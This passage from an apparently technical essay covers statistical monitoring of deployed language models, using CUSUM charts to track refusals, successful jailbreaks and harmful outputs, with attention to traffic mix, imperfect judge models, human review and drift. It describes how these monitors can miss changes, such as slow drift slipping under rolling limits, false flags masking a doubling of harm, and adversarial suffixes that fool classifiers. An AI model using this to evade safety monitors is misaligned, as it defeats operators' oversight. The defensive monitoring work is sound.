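None of the methods that learn the baseline from the monitored stream can cope with a very early change, because a log that is almost entirely post-change looks like a log with no change. Saha and Ramdas put a number on this. If a detector's total false-alarm probability is at most α over all candidate baselines, and the change comes after T independent observations, its chance of ever raising an alarm is at most

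$$\frac{T\,D(P\|Q)+\ln 2}{\ln(1/\alpha)},$$

where P is the old distribution and Q the new one. For a rise from 1% to 2.5% after 100 requests and α = 1%, that is 28%, however long monitoring continues. A fault that is present from the first request of a new release can therefore only show up against an outside reference, such as the previous version's log. When such a log exists and contains a hundred or more ones, an ordinary CUSUM with a safety margin looks like the best default.

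### Errors in the estimated autocorrelation

The autocorrelation ρ also has to be estimated from the baseline log, and the estimate depends mostly on how often one refusal immediately follows another. With a refusal rate of 1% and ρ = 0.20, a log of 14,850 outcomes contains about 149 refusals. The chance that the outcome right after a refusal is another refusal is 20.8%. Estimating this chance from the log gives a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, which is also roughly the standard error of the estimate of ρ.

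On the ordinary chart with its threshold raised to 407, the run length is 16,830 if the true ρ is 0.20. By the same kind of approximation as before, it falls to about 13,700 if ρ is one standard error higher, and to about 11,200 if the baseline rate is one standard error higher instead. With this much data, error in the estimated rate is therefore a bigger concern than error in the estimated ρ.

It is easier to miss a weak dependence. Among 99 refusals, about one should be immediately followed by another if outcomes are independent, and about six if ρ = 0.05. An operator who took four or more such repeats as a sign of dependence would miss a ρ of 0.05 about one time in six. Mousavi and Reynolds calculated that, for a baseline of 0.1%, this ρ cuts the run length of a CUSUM designed for independent outcomes from 50,760 to 33,857.

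With the ordinary chart, the operator can add a margin here too, by choosing the threshold for a value of ρ above the estimate. This isn't a safe choice with the Markov CUSUM, because overestimating ρ causes extra false alarms, as underestimating it does.

### Baseline data that already contain a change

If refusals rose from 1% to 2.5% halfway through the baseline period, the estimated baseline would be their average, 1.75%. A chart designed to detect a rise to 2.5 times that baseline tends upwards only when the refusal rate is above about 2.9%, so it could run for a very long time at the faulty rate of 2.5% without an alarm. *An overview of Phase I analysis for process improvement and monitoring* (2014) recommends plotting the baseline data and using other statistical methods alongside a control chart. The finished-series CUSUM test from the section on batch counts is one such method.

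Quality engineers often filter the baseline as well. *Evaluation of Phase I analysis scenarios on Phase II performance* describes the usual loop, in which they estimate the parameters, set the limits, remove outliers and repeat until the limits are reliable. But *Phase I Control Charts for Independent Bernoulli Data* shows that the chance of a false alarm in such a check grows with the number of samples.

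Removing every sample that exceeds the limit can therefore damage a good baseline. If 9,900 unchanged outcomes are split into 99 batches of 100, there is an 84% chance that at least one batch exceeds the three-sigma limit, which here means four or more refusals. Deleting all such batches lowers the estimated rate from 1% to 0.94% on average. This bias shortens the example chart's run length by about a third. An operator should delete a batch only after finding a cause for it, such as an outage or a known bad update.

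## When does a change in AI traffic raise an alarm although the model has not changed?

A baseline refusal rate estimated from last month's log depends on that month's users as well as on the model. If different people use the system, or the same people ask for different things, the refusal rate can shift even if the model has not changed.

Real traffic departs from both assumptions behind the textbook average run length, which are that outcomes are independent and that the stream is stationary, meaning its probabilities are the same at all times.

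| Feature of the traffic | Independence | Stationarity |
|---|---|---|
| Many turns in one conversation | Broken | Intact |
| Heavy users and automated accounts | Broken | Broken when they start or stop |
| Jailbreak prompts copied after publication | Broken | Broken |
| Daily and weekly cycles | Intact at any given hour | Broken |
| New customers or languages | Intact | Broken |
| Updates to the model, system prompt or filters | Intact | Broken |
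| Attackers who change tactics when blocked | Broken | Broken |

The Markov CUSUM and the raised thresholds from the earlier sections assume a constant long-run rate, so they fully solve the problem only for the top row.

### Requests that share a source

Correlation between the turns of a conversation matters more for some uses of a system than for others. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analyses WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. Greetings and chitchat averaged 1.05 turns per conversation and translation 1.35, while conversations about learning and advice were longer. An average of 1.05 means that at most one conversation in twenty has a second turn, so runs of refusals within these conversations must be rare. They could be more common in a tutoring service, where conversations are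 longer. There seem to be no public figures for the correlation between refusals within a conversation.

Conversations from the same user can depend considerably on one another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used WildChat and a second public log to estimate how a refusal affects whether the user continues. The main analysis includes a model only if the confidence interval for this effect is at most 12 percentage points wide when computed as if all conversations were independent. Grouping one set of 29,936 GPT-3.5 Turbo conversations by user widened the interval to 28 points, so for this question they carried less than a fifth of the information that the independent calculation assumed. The figure concerns what users did next, not refusals, but a chart that ignores repeat users has the same problem.

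Automated accounts are an extreme case. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) searched WildChat for templates, defined as sets of at least 100 conversations with the same first 500 characters. They found 774, which made up 39% of the dataset. The most common, instructions for a chatbot in a gaming group, accounted for about 200,000 conversations, or 6%. Most of the largest templates came in intense spikes. If a safety filter began to block that most common template, the refusal rate across the dataset would rise by about six points, and by much more on the days of a spike. WildChat is unusual, as Hicke and Tomlinson stress, because its free interface attracted scripts and very active users, but a company that sells API access may well see similar bursts.

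Jailbreak prompts copied from a forum should behave like these templates. The copies arrive together, and a system that refuses one will probably refuse most of them. On the +60/−1/320 chart, six refused copies within 46 requests are enough for an alarm, even though they amount to little more than one observation. Counting near-identical prompts once per day would remove most of this effect, but would also hide how widely a prompt is spreading. There appear to be no public measurements of how quickly published jailbreaks spread through a commercial service.

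### When the mix of users changes

Suppose a service has two groups of users. The system refuses 1% of the first group's requests and 6% of the second's, and neither figure ever changes. While the second group sends 10% of the traffic, the overall refusal rate is

$$0.9\times1\%+0.1\times6\%=1.5\%.$$

When its share rises to 20%, the overall rate becomes

$$0.8\times1\%+0.2\times6\%=2.0\%.$$

The refusal rate has risen by a third although the model has not changed. The rate would also have risen to 2.0% if the traffic shares had stayed the same and the model had refused a third more often in both groups, at 1.33% and 8%. The pooled stream of zeros and ones does not distinguish the two cases.

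Suppose a chart has a baseline of 1.5% and a design rate of 2.5%. Each refusal adds about 50 points, each answer subtracts 1, and the alarm is set at 405. The chart then averages about 29,000 requests between false alarms. At the new mix, the approximation from the last section gives an average of about 3,200. A service with 10,000 requests a day would go from one alarm every three days to three a day, even if all requests were independent. A later section describes Leong's experiments, which measured false alarms under mixed traffic on real language models.

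Refusal rates can differ by language and by type of request. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-4o refused no open-ended medical questions in English, 1.5% in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. The counts are small, with about eight refusals in Zulu if the nine languages had equal shares of the 3,600 responses. But with rates like these, if Zulu grew from 1% to 10% of requests to an otherwise English service, the overall refusal rate would rise from 0.02% to 0.2%. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 WildChat conversations about programming. The model refused at least once in 31% of them, and in 63% of those in which people wanted something other than text, such as an image.

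The mix also changes faster than individual users' habits. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Simple factual look-ups fell from 62% to 49% of all tasks, mostly because newcomers had different habits, while individual users hardly changed what they did. As in the example, the groups were stable and their shares changed. Neither study reports refusal rates alongside the changing shares, so it is unknown how much such shifts have changed a real refusal rate.

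### Scoring each request against its own risk

Surgeons face the same problem, because a hospital that accepts sicker patients will see more deaths. To address it, Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000) introduced the risk-adjusted CUSUM, mentioned in the section on batch counts, in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*. A model fitted to past operations predicts each patient's risk. The chart is designed to detect a change in the odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.

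For an AI service, let p_t be the normal chance that the system refuses request t, given its language, topic and whatever else the operator knows about it. A change multiplies the odds of refusal by R. The new probability of a refusal is then Rp_t/(1 − p_t + Rp_t), and the log-likelihood ratio of the outcome X_t is, in the compact form that Wittenberg (2022) uses in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*,

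$$L_t=X_t\ln R-\ln(1-p_t+R\,p_t).$$

The rest of the CUSUM stays the same. With R = 2, a refusal scores 0.683 in the 1% group and 0.635 in the 6% group, while an answer scores −0.010 and −0.058 respectively. An answer to a risky request, meaning one in the 6% group, is thus nearly six times as strong a sign as one in the 1% group that the system has not become stricter. When the share of risky requests doubles, the average score therefore goes from −0.0044 to −0.0058 per request, and the sum falls slightly faster instead of climbing.

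Steiner and colleagues tried the method on 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. Trainee surgeons lost 2.5% of their patients, compared with 6.6% overall, and an ordinary CUSUM signalled in March 1995 that they were doing unusually well. Another signalled before the end of 1994 that an experienced surgeon was doing badly. Both signals disappeared after risk adjustment, because the trainees had been given the easy cases. With about 9,600 patients between false alarms on each chart, the likelihood-based scores took 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, while the simpler sum of observed minus expected deaths took 485.

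The e^h bound survives any change in the mix. Before a change, the likelihood ratio of the next outcome averages

$$\frac{p_tR+(1-p_t)}{1-p_t+R\,p_t}=1,$$

whatever p_t is, provided that p_t is the true chance given everything observed so far. The average run length itself does depend on the mix. In the two-group example, a fixed threshold gives roughly 30% more false alarms after the share doubles, since the second group's requests carry more evidence and the sum moves in larger steps. Wittenberg compared more than 100,000 scenarios based on the surgical data and found that a changing patient mix almost doubled the expected number of false alarms in some of them. That is much better than the ninefold increase on the unadjusted chart, but an operator who has promised a particular run length should recalculate the threshold when the mix moves. It is also possible to recompute the threshold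 continually by simulation, from the risks of the requests that actually arrived.

Errors in the risk model can cause false alarms when traffic changes. Suppose the model predicts a refusal rate of 6% for a group whose true rate is 7%, and 1% for a group whose true rate is 0.89%. At the old traffic shares the two errors cancel, so the overall prediction of 1.5% matches the true rate. At the new shares the system refuses 2.1% of requests against a predicted 2.0%, which gives the chart a small permanent bias towards an alarm.

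Steiner and colleagues approve of leaving some subjective judgements out of the risk score, because a surgeon who rates patients as sicker than they are will always seem to outperform the prediction. A risk score for a language model has a similar fault if it is computed from the whole conversation, including the model's own earlier answers. If an update makes those answers more provocative, the predicted risk rises along with the refusals and hides the update's effect. Scoring only the user's messages is safer, though even those can depend on earlier answers. Kireyev's risk measure is a moderation score for the opening message, which the model cannot have influenced.

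Separate charts for each group need no common odds ratio, and they show which group changed. In the example, a change in the shares has no effect on either chart. But a small group takes longer to produce evidence, more charts produce more false alarms in total, and the mix within each group can also shift. I would add a chart of the shares themselves to any of these arrangements. This has almost no drawback in practice, since each request provides almost sixty times as much evidence about a rise in the second group's share from 10% to 20% as about the resulting rise in the overall refusal rate.

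### Days, nights and weekends

*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, classified 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025 and found that topics varied by time of day, day of the week and season. On desktop computers, work and careers became the leading topic between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. Programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends, and religion and philosophy rose in the ranking late at night. Topics linked to schoolwork declined in the summer. The study ranks topics but does not give refusal rates. Companies that publish such rates usually give a single average, like Anthropic's figure for Fable 5 in the first section, which can't show whether Monday morning differs from Saturday night.

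If the refusal rate varies over the day, the effect on a chart can be large. Suppose a service has 10,000 requests a day, half of them at a refusal rate of 1% and half at 2%. The average is 1.5%, the same as the baseline of the pooled chart above. That chart was designed to raise a false alarm every three days, but it would now raise more than one a day, nearly all of them in the half of the cycle with the 2% rate. If time of day is ignored, the correlation between neighbouring outcomes is only 0.0017, too small to notice in a log. But it extends over thousands of requests, so hourly counts have about 1.7 times the binomial variance. The same cycle has a larger effect on busier services. At 100,000 requests a day, hourly counts have eight times the binomial variance.

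The remedy is a baseline that varies with the time of day and the day of the week. Each outcome is then scored for its hour, just as it would be for its risk. A separate baseline for every hour of the week needs a lot of data. At 10,000 requests a day and a 1% refusal rate, each of the 168 hours collects about four refusals a week, so collecting a hundred refusals per hour would take 24 weeks. Four blocks a day, with weekends separate, need about two weeks. A smooth curve fitted by regression needs an amount of data somewhere in between. None of these would have accounted for the surge in conversations about relationships that Costa-Gomes and colleagues saw around Valentine's Day, because two weeks of baseline data contain no holidays.

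A baseline that follows recent traffic would adapt to such changes without a calendar, but it could miss slow changes, as the last section described. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five language-model agents that learned from one another. Fixed limits repeatedly flagged this ordinary learning. Limits based on the latest 200 time steps avoided those alarms and still detected an agent that took no more than ten steps to turn against the others. When the agent took 800 steps, the measurements stayed mostly inside the limits. The researchers conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. It should be less severe for a daily cycle, since an operator can estimate the cycle from a fixed reference period and then keep that estimate unchanged.

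### Updates and fixed test prompts

A provider can change the refusal rate without changing the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a filter on the request, the model's own written refusal and a filter on the finished answer. On one benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, the provider's classifier blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% of prompts and the model itself wrote a refusal on another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusal. The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, can also change overnight, and Xie adds changes to retrieved documents, tools and refusal policy. Logging the layer that refused and the exact model version with every outcome makes an alarm much easier to explain. Kireyev recorded the exact version because one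 model name can stand for different versions over time.

After an announced update, an operator can restart the sum at zero, as Steiner and colleagues suggest after a change in surgical procedure. This preserves the false-alarm guarantee, since lowering the sum can only delay an alarm. Replacing the baseline too is riskier. If the update doubled the refusal rate, estimating the baseline from the following week would make the doubled rate the new normal. It seems wiser to compare the new version with the old baseline first and to adopt a new baseline only after someone has accepted the difference. Restarting also requires knowing when updates happen, and customers of an outside provider often don't know.

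When the same test prompts are run every night, a lasting shift in the results points to a change in the system rather than in users' requests. Viewing these results alongside a chart of live traffic helps narrow down the cause of an alarm.

| Live outcomes | Fixed prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted | Shifted | The system changed |
| Shifted | Stable | The traffic changed, or the system changed only for requests unlike the test prompts |
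| Stable | Shifted | The system changed in an area that few users reach, or a change in traffic offset it |

A new kind of attack would appear in the middle row. A test set written in January contains no jailbreak invented in March, so its results will remain just as reassuring while the new jailbreak succeeds. Adding new prompts to the old set would change its baseline, so the new prompts should form a second set with its own baseline.

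Many prompts also give almost no warning of a small shift. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* screened 7,664 prompts and kept between 9 and 144 per model that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Refusal rates on these borderline prompts are likely to change first when a system becomes slightly stricter or laxer, but a random selection would contain very few of them. Prompts that a system always refuses are still worth keeping, because a single answer to one is informative.

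### Users who react to refusals

A refusal can change what the user does next, which none of the remedies so far takes into account. Kireyev's study estimates this effect. Because language models' responses are partly random, the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, and the study compares what users did after each. In seven of the 13 datasets with enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. In one of those six, the estimate was that refusals made users more likely to send another message, though it was very uncertain, and Kireyev attributes it to persistent users who retried the refused request.

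When attackers retry after refusals, making a model harder to jailbreak can increase the number of refusals. Suppose a jailbreak works on 5% of attempts and every attacker retries until it does. An attacker then needs 20 attempts on average, which leaves 19 refusals and one success in the log. If an update halves the success rate to 2.5%, the average rises to 40 attempts, with 39 refusals and one success. A chart of successes per attempt shows the improvement, but a chart of successes per attacker shows no change because every attacker still succeeds. Real attackers give up at some point, so the actual drop in successes per attacker will be somewhere between zero and half.

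Retrying alone does not invalidate the e^h bound for a chart of successes per attempt. The bound requires the correct chance of success for each attempt given the past, and in this example that chance stays at 5% however many attempts have failed. Learning invalidates the bound because it changes that chance. An attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal has a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first, and one who posts the result raises the chance for other attackers. Public logs don't seem to include any measurement of how fast this happens. Grouping attempts by account keeps the dependence caused by one attacker's learning within a group, but it doesn't do this for what attackers learn from one another.

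### When is such an alarm false?

Whether an alarm caused by a change in traffic is false depends on what the team meant to monitor. Suppose a service handles 100,000 conversations a day, including ten jailbreak attempts that each have a 5% chance of success, so that one succeeds every two days on average. If attempts rise to 100 a day and the model stays the same, the average rises to five successes a day. The engineers responsible for the model would consider an alarm false, because each attempt is as likely to fail as before. The people responsible for misuse would consider it true and urgent, because ten times as much harmful material is getting out.

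The choice of denominator determines which purpose the chart serves. In this example, successes per conversation rise tenfold, while successes per attempt don't change. Counting attempts requires a classifier to identify them, including those that weren't refused, and a change in that classifier can look like a change in traffic, as the next section explains. Risk adjustment, like dividing by attempts, removes the surge from the chart, which is right for the engineers but would be a serious mistake for the misuse team.

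A chart of successes per conversation can also miss a real change in the model, and this error is easier to overlook than a false alarm. If attempts fall by half while each attempt's chance of success doubles, successes per conversation stay the same. The misuse team has no more harm to deal with than before, but the model's defences have weakened, and the next surge in attempts will reveal it. A team that cares about both harm and the model's defences should chart successes per attempt as well as successes per conversation. It should decide in advance which changes each chart should ignore, because after an alarm it is tempting to dismiss any surge as normal traffic.

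## What if the outcomes are labelled by an imperfect classifier, in part or late?

Charting successful jailbreaks requires knowing which attempts succeeded. A refusal often leaves a machine-readable mark, but deciding whether an answer was harmful takes judgement, and a service with thousands of answers a day usually has another model decide. This labeller can miss harmful outputs or flag harmless ones. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags.

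### A doubling that looks like a rise of 7%

If a share p of outputs is harmful, and the labeller has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the share it flags is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose harmful outputs double from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the labeller has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The flagged share then goes from

$$0.8\times0.1\%+1\%\times99.9\%=1.079\%\quad\text{to}\quad 0.8\times0.2\%+1\%\times99.8\%=1.158\%.$$

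Before the change, about 93% of the flags are false, and these hide most of the doubling. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives the evidence per output. With perfect labels it is

$$0.002\ln\frac{0.002}{0.001}+0.998\ln\frac{0.998}{0.999}=0.000387,$$

and with the labeller's flags it is

$$0.01158\ln\frac{0.01158}{0.01079}+0.98842\ln\frac{0.98842}{0.98921}=0.0000286,$$

which is 13.5 times less. At very high thresholds the delay grows by the same factor. At realistic ones it grows somewhat less, because a chart that gains evidence slowly also raises false alarms less often and can use a lower threshold. With 10,000 outputs a day and one false alarm a year, the approximations from the earlier sections give a delay of about 15,600 outputs with perfect labels and 129,000 with the flags, or 1.6 days and 13 days.

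Nearly all of this loss comes from false positives. A labeller that missed a fifth of harmful outputs but never flagged a harmless one would lose only a fifth of the evidence, whereas one that caught every harmful output but kept the 1% false-positive rate would lose almost nine tenths.

The false-alarm guarantee still holds if the labeller's error rates stay constant and the operator estimates the baseline from the same labeller's flags. The chart then monitors the share of outcomes flagged, which stays constant as long as the true rate of unsafe outcomes does.

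An operator who wants the true rate can solve the first formula for p:

$$\hat p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator of 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to model judges. It only shifts and rescales the flagged share, so it adds no evidence, and it is unreliable when harm is rare. An estimate of the false-positive rate from 1,000 harmless outputs has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, three times the rate of harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a worse failure in a judge of customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one batch, human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects but the judge flagged nothing, so the corrected estimate was zero or less.

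### How accurate are current labellers?

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six jailbreak judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. One set, JailMeter-Eva, has 330 answers from GPT-4o mini. None is an outright refusal, and 73 count as successful jailbreaks. The best judge, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, while the JailbreakBench judge gives a single overall verdict. The table below shows the sensitivities implied by Mu's figures. Its last three columns apply each judge's error rates to a set of test prompts whose true success rate rises from 5% to 10%.

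| Judge | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Flagged before | Flagged after | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADES | 92% | 3.9% | 8.3% | 12.7% | 54% |
| JailbreakBench | 75% | 11.7% | 14.9% | 18.1% | 18% |

On the other set, 400 answers that include refusals, JADES had a false-positive rate of 5.8%. Both sets are small and in English, and each comes from the team that developed one of the six judges. These figures are therefore only a rough guide to how a judge would perform on a particular service.

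Error rates also depend heavily on what people ask. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Anthropic's system, reports false positives on 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and on 26% of chemistry questions from GPQA, a much harder science benchmark. The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of production traffic, so its false-positive rate there was at most about 0.05%. With that rate and a sensitivity of 80%, the labeller in the example would keep just over half of the evidence instead of a thirteenth.

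*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic about safety judges. It checked them against 6,642 human labels on the results of attacks, and reports accuracy only slightly better than chance when the attack, the model and the topic vary. But the human labellers saw only outputs that another judge had already flagged, so the sample is harder than ordinary traffic and can't be used to estimate how much harm the judges miss.

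The same audit found that the judge's mistakes inflate the measured success rate of attacks that make many attempts. This matters when a team chooses its unit. A test might make 100 attempts per prompt and record a jailbreak when any of them is flagged. If the judge's false-positive rate is 1% and its mistakes are independent, the test will record a jailbreak on about 63% of prompts even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

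Some studies report the share of alarms that are false, which differs from the false-positive rate. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, found that between 39% and 58% of the alarms from monitors of AI agents concerned safe behaviour. On a service where harm is rarer, a larger share of the same monitors' alarms would be false, even if the false-positive rate were the same.

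### When the labeller changes

In the example, the doubling of harm raised the flagged share to 1.158%. If harm had stayed at 0.1% and the labeller's false-positive rate had risen from 1% to 1.08%, the flagged share would have been 1.159%. No one could tell these two cases apart from a chart of the flags. A new version of the judge, a reworded judging prompt or a changed cut-off could each cause such a rise in the false-positive rate, and if the judge runs on an outside provider's model, the team may not know that anything changed.

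The remedy is to keep a fixed set of old outputs with their original verdicts and have the labeller rescore them regularly. Because these outputs never change, a lasting shift in their verdicts must come from the labeller. Rescoring the same outputs can also detect smaller changes than comparing separate samples. On 10,000 outputs, the rise to 1.08% means about eight extra flags, too few to notice between two separate samples of that size. But if the labeller always gives the same verdict on the same output, even one changed verdict shows that the labeller has changed. Many judges are partly random (Mu ran five of the six at a setting that allows this), so the team should first score the set several times with an unchanged judge to learn how often verdicts flip by chance.

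If the verdicts on old outputs have shifted, the team still has to find out whether the system changed too. The simplest way is to run the old labeller on the new outputs, which requires a saved copy of it. For a planned upgrade, the team can run both labellers side by side for a few weeks to establish a baseline for the new one before retiring the old one.

Stable verdicts on old outputs don't prove that the judge still works on new ones, and only fresh human labels can reveal whether it makes more mistakes there. An update to the monitored model may change how it writes, and the judge may make more mistakes on the new style. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with one shared pair of error rates can reverse which of them looks better. A change in traffic can also lead to more mistakes. Going by the chemistry figures, if the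 share of requests that are hard questions like those in GPQA rose by a third of a percentage point, the false-positive rate would rise by the same 0.08 points as before.

### Which outputs should people review?

The service described earlier produces 10,000 outputs a day, ten of them harmful. The labeller flags about 108 a day, including eight of the ten harmful ones. Suppose human reviewers can read 200 outputs a day and make no mistakes.

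A random daily sample of 200 outputs would contain a harmful one on fewer than one day in five. Reading everything the labeller flagged, and recording a 1 only when a reviewer confirms the harm, works much better. This keeps 80% of the evidence. When the harm rate doubles, the charted rate goes from 0.08% to 0.16%, and the chart detects the change after about 18,800 outputs, which takes 1.9 days instead of 13, plus review time.

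This chart counts only the harmful outputs that the labeller flags. If harm doubled while sensitivity fell from 80% to 40%, reviewers would still confirm eight cases a day. The other 92 reviews should therefore go to a random sample of the 9,892 unflagged outputs. Each unflagged output then has about a 1 in 107.5 chance of review, so each harmful one found counts as 107.5. At 80% sensitivity, the estimate averages 8 + 2 = 10 harmful outputs a day, which is correct. Without these weights, the operator would divide about eight harmful outputs by 200 reviews and estimate a rate of 4%, which is forty times too high.

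The weighted estimate is unbiased but noisy. Even over 30 days, its standard error is about 27%, and nearly all of that comes from the few misses, which have large weights. The estimate works as a monthly check on sensitivity but is too slow to replace the chart.

*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used this kind of weighting to study security rules written for coding agents. Annotators labelled 60 rules from each of three groups formed by a classifier, and each label represented between 2.4 and 63 rules. The classifier's estimate of the share of rules covered by built-in controls, 16.6%, was well above what the human labels supported.

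Skipping outputs on which the automated judge is very confident can be counterproductive in a sequential test, as Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) show in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*. A confident verdict that turns out to be wrong gets a very large weight, so the test has to bet cautiously in case one appears, even if none ever does. Under the usual rule of labelling where the judge is least certain, the test needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their own rule sets a minimum chance of review, which is higher when a wrong verdict could distort the estimate more.

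### Prediction-powered monitoring

Human labels can also correct the automatic ones statistically. This approach starts from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), which proposed monitoring a model's error rate directly and ignoring harmless changes in its inputs. The method computes an upper limit for the normal error rate and, as true labels arrive, a lower limit for the current rate that holds at all times. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, but the method uses only outputs with true labels.

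Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add the unreviewed outputs. At each step, their estimate of the harm rate is

$$\hat R_t=\eta\,\bar A_{\text{unreviewed}}+\big(\bar H-\eta\,\bar A\big)_{\text{reviewed}},$$

where Ā is the average automatic label, H̄ the average human label and η the weight given to the automatic labels. If the labeller flags too much, it does so on both groups, and the error cancels on average. The false-alarm probability is again at most δ, however bad the labeller is. The method needs independent samples, at least one randomly chosen human label at every step, and an η set from earlier data only.

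In their test on a language model, each step had one true label and 15 automatic ones. From step 200 the model received questions it couldn't answer, and its average error rate passed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 when the monitor used only true labels. It came earlier with better labellers, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with the weakest. In runs without a change, false alarms stayed below the target of 15%. The improvement is modest for a monitor with sixteen times as many labels.

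Prediction-powered monitoring helps little when harm is rare. In the service above, the correlation between a flag and true harm is 0.24. With random review, the best η reduces the variance of the estimate by at most 6%, and η = 1 makes the variance about ten times larger than with human labels alone. The method suits common outcomes and accurate labellers. For rare harm, reading all the flagged outputs is a better use of reviewers' time.

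A second limitation is that, when conditions may drift, both methods test the average rate since monitoring began, so an alarm raised soon after a real increase can count as false. Suppose harm doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% after a quiet year, and the tolerance is 0.02 percentage points. The average doesn't pass 0.12% for another 91 days, and until then any alarm counts as false. *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, in the documentation of the software library glide, gives a simulated example of the effect. Each week had 100 automatic labels and 20 human ones, and the error rate began to climb from 28% after week 15. The alarm came in week 38, when the rate had reached about 55%. On a stream with no change, the monitor raised no alarms in 50 weeks, while computing a new confidence interval each week gave four false alarms. The monitor's settings allowed a 30% chance of a false alarm, which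 is more than most teams would accept.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to avoid the long average with Lorden's construction, which starts a new test at every step. The guarantee then becomes an average run length of at least 1/δ. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, use a similar approach with bets that combine predictions and a few true labels. On a stream of errors from a model that classifies forests, their method found a change that did not show up in the true labels alone. In a related test, treating the predictions as true labels produced a confident false alarm.

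The drawback is a limit on the size of the bets. If a bet can multiply the gambler's money by any factor between a and b, the chance of review must be at least 1 − a/b. For the bet suited to detecting a rate that doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, this means reviewing at least half of all outputs. Smaller bets need fewer reviews, but evidence accumulates more slowly.

### Labels that arrive late

If every review takes three days, every detection comes three days later. The detection delay of the confirmed-flags chart rises from 1.9 days to 4.9, which is still much shorter than the 13 days with automatic labels. But automatic labels are faster for a sudden failure, since flags on half of all outputs need no confirmation. A team can run both charts, with the thresholds adjusted for having two.

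When some reviews take longer than others, verdicts can also enter the stream out of order. Suppose a reviewer enters a day's verdicts on 1,000 outputs, of which 1% are harmful on average, and puts the harmful ones first. The +60/−1/320 chart then receives about ten harmful verdicts in a row, and six are enough to raise an alarm. This would cause a false alarm on about 93% of days. Entering verdicts in the order of the original requests prevents the problem.

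Scoring verdicts as they arrive is also unsafe if harmful cases take longer to review. Suppose reviewers clear a harmless output in one day but need five to confirm a harmful one. If traffic halves overnight, harmless verdicts halve from the next day, while harmful verdicts still come from the earlier, busier days. For four days, the harmful share of arriving verdicts is about twice the true rate, although the system has not changed. The e^h bound fails here because a verdict's arrival time carries information about the verdict. Counting pending cases as harmless understates the harmful rate instead, so the most recent days always look safe.

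The safe procedure is to score outputs in the order of the requests and wait for any missing verdict. One difficult case can then delay the whole chart, so the team needs a deadline. If a case is still open after, say, five days, the team can score it as harmful, both in the baseline data and during monitoring. The chart then monitors a slightly different outcome, "confirmed or unresolved after five days", whose rate will also rise if the reviewers fall behind.

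## What have experiments on language-model systems found?

Nobody appears to have published a test of CUSUM on a log of refusals, flags or successful jailbreaks from a deployed language model. The closest experiments track classifier scores across many prompts, compare a model's refusals on different dates, or look for problems within a single conversation or answer.

### Four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift

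Jun Wen Leong ran the largest of these experiments in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. Like a deployment-level chart, the experiment monitored a stream of separate prompts, but each observation was the probability of harm that a safety classifier assigned to a prompt rather than a flag. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 altered ones. The altered prompts were paraphrased harmful requests, mixed-language requests, harmful passages placed in long texts, real jailbreaks from public collections, or requests with a computer-optimised suffix meant to fool a classifier.

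The detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. For every possible cut-off, it calculates the share of scores below the cut-off in each group. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. Leong ran 50 harmless streams, recorded the highest KS statistic in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of those 50 values.

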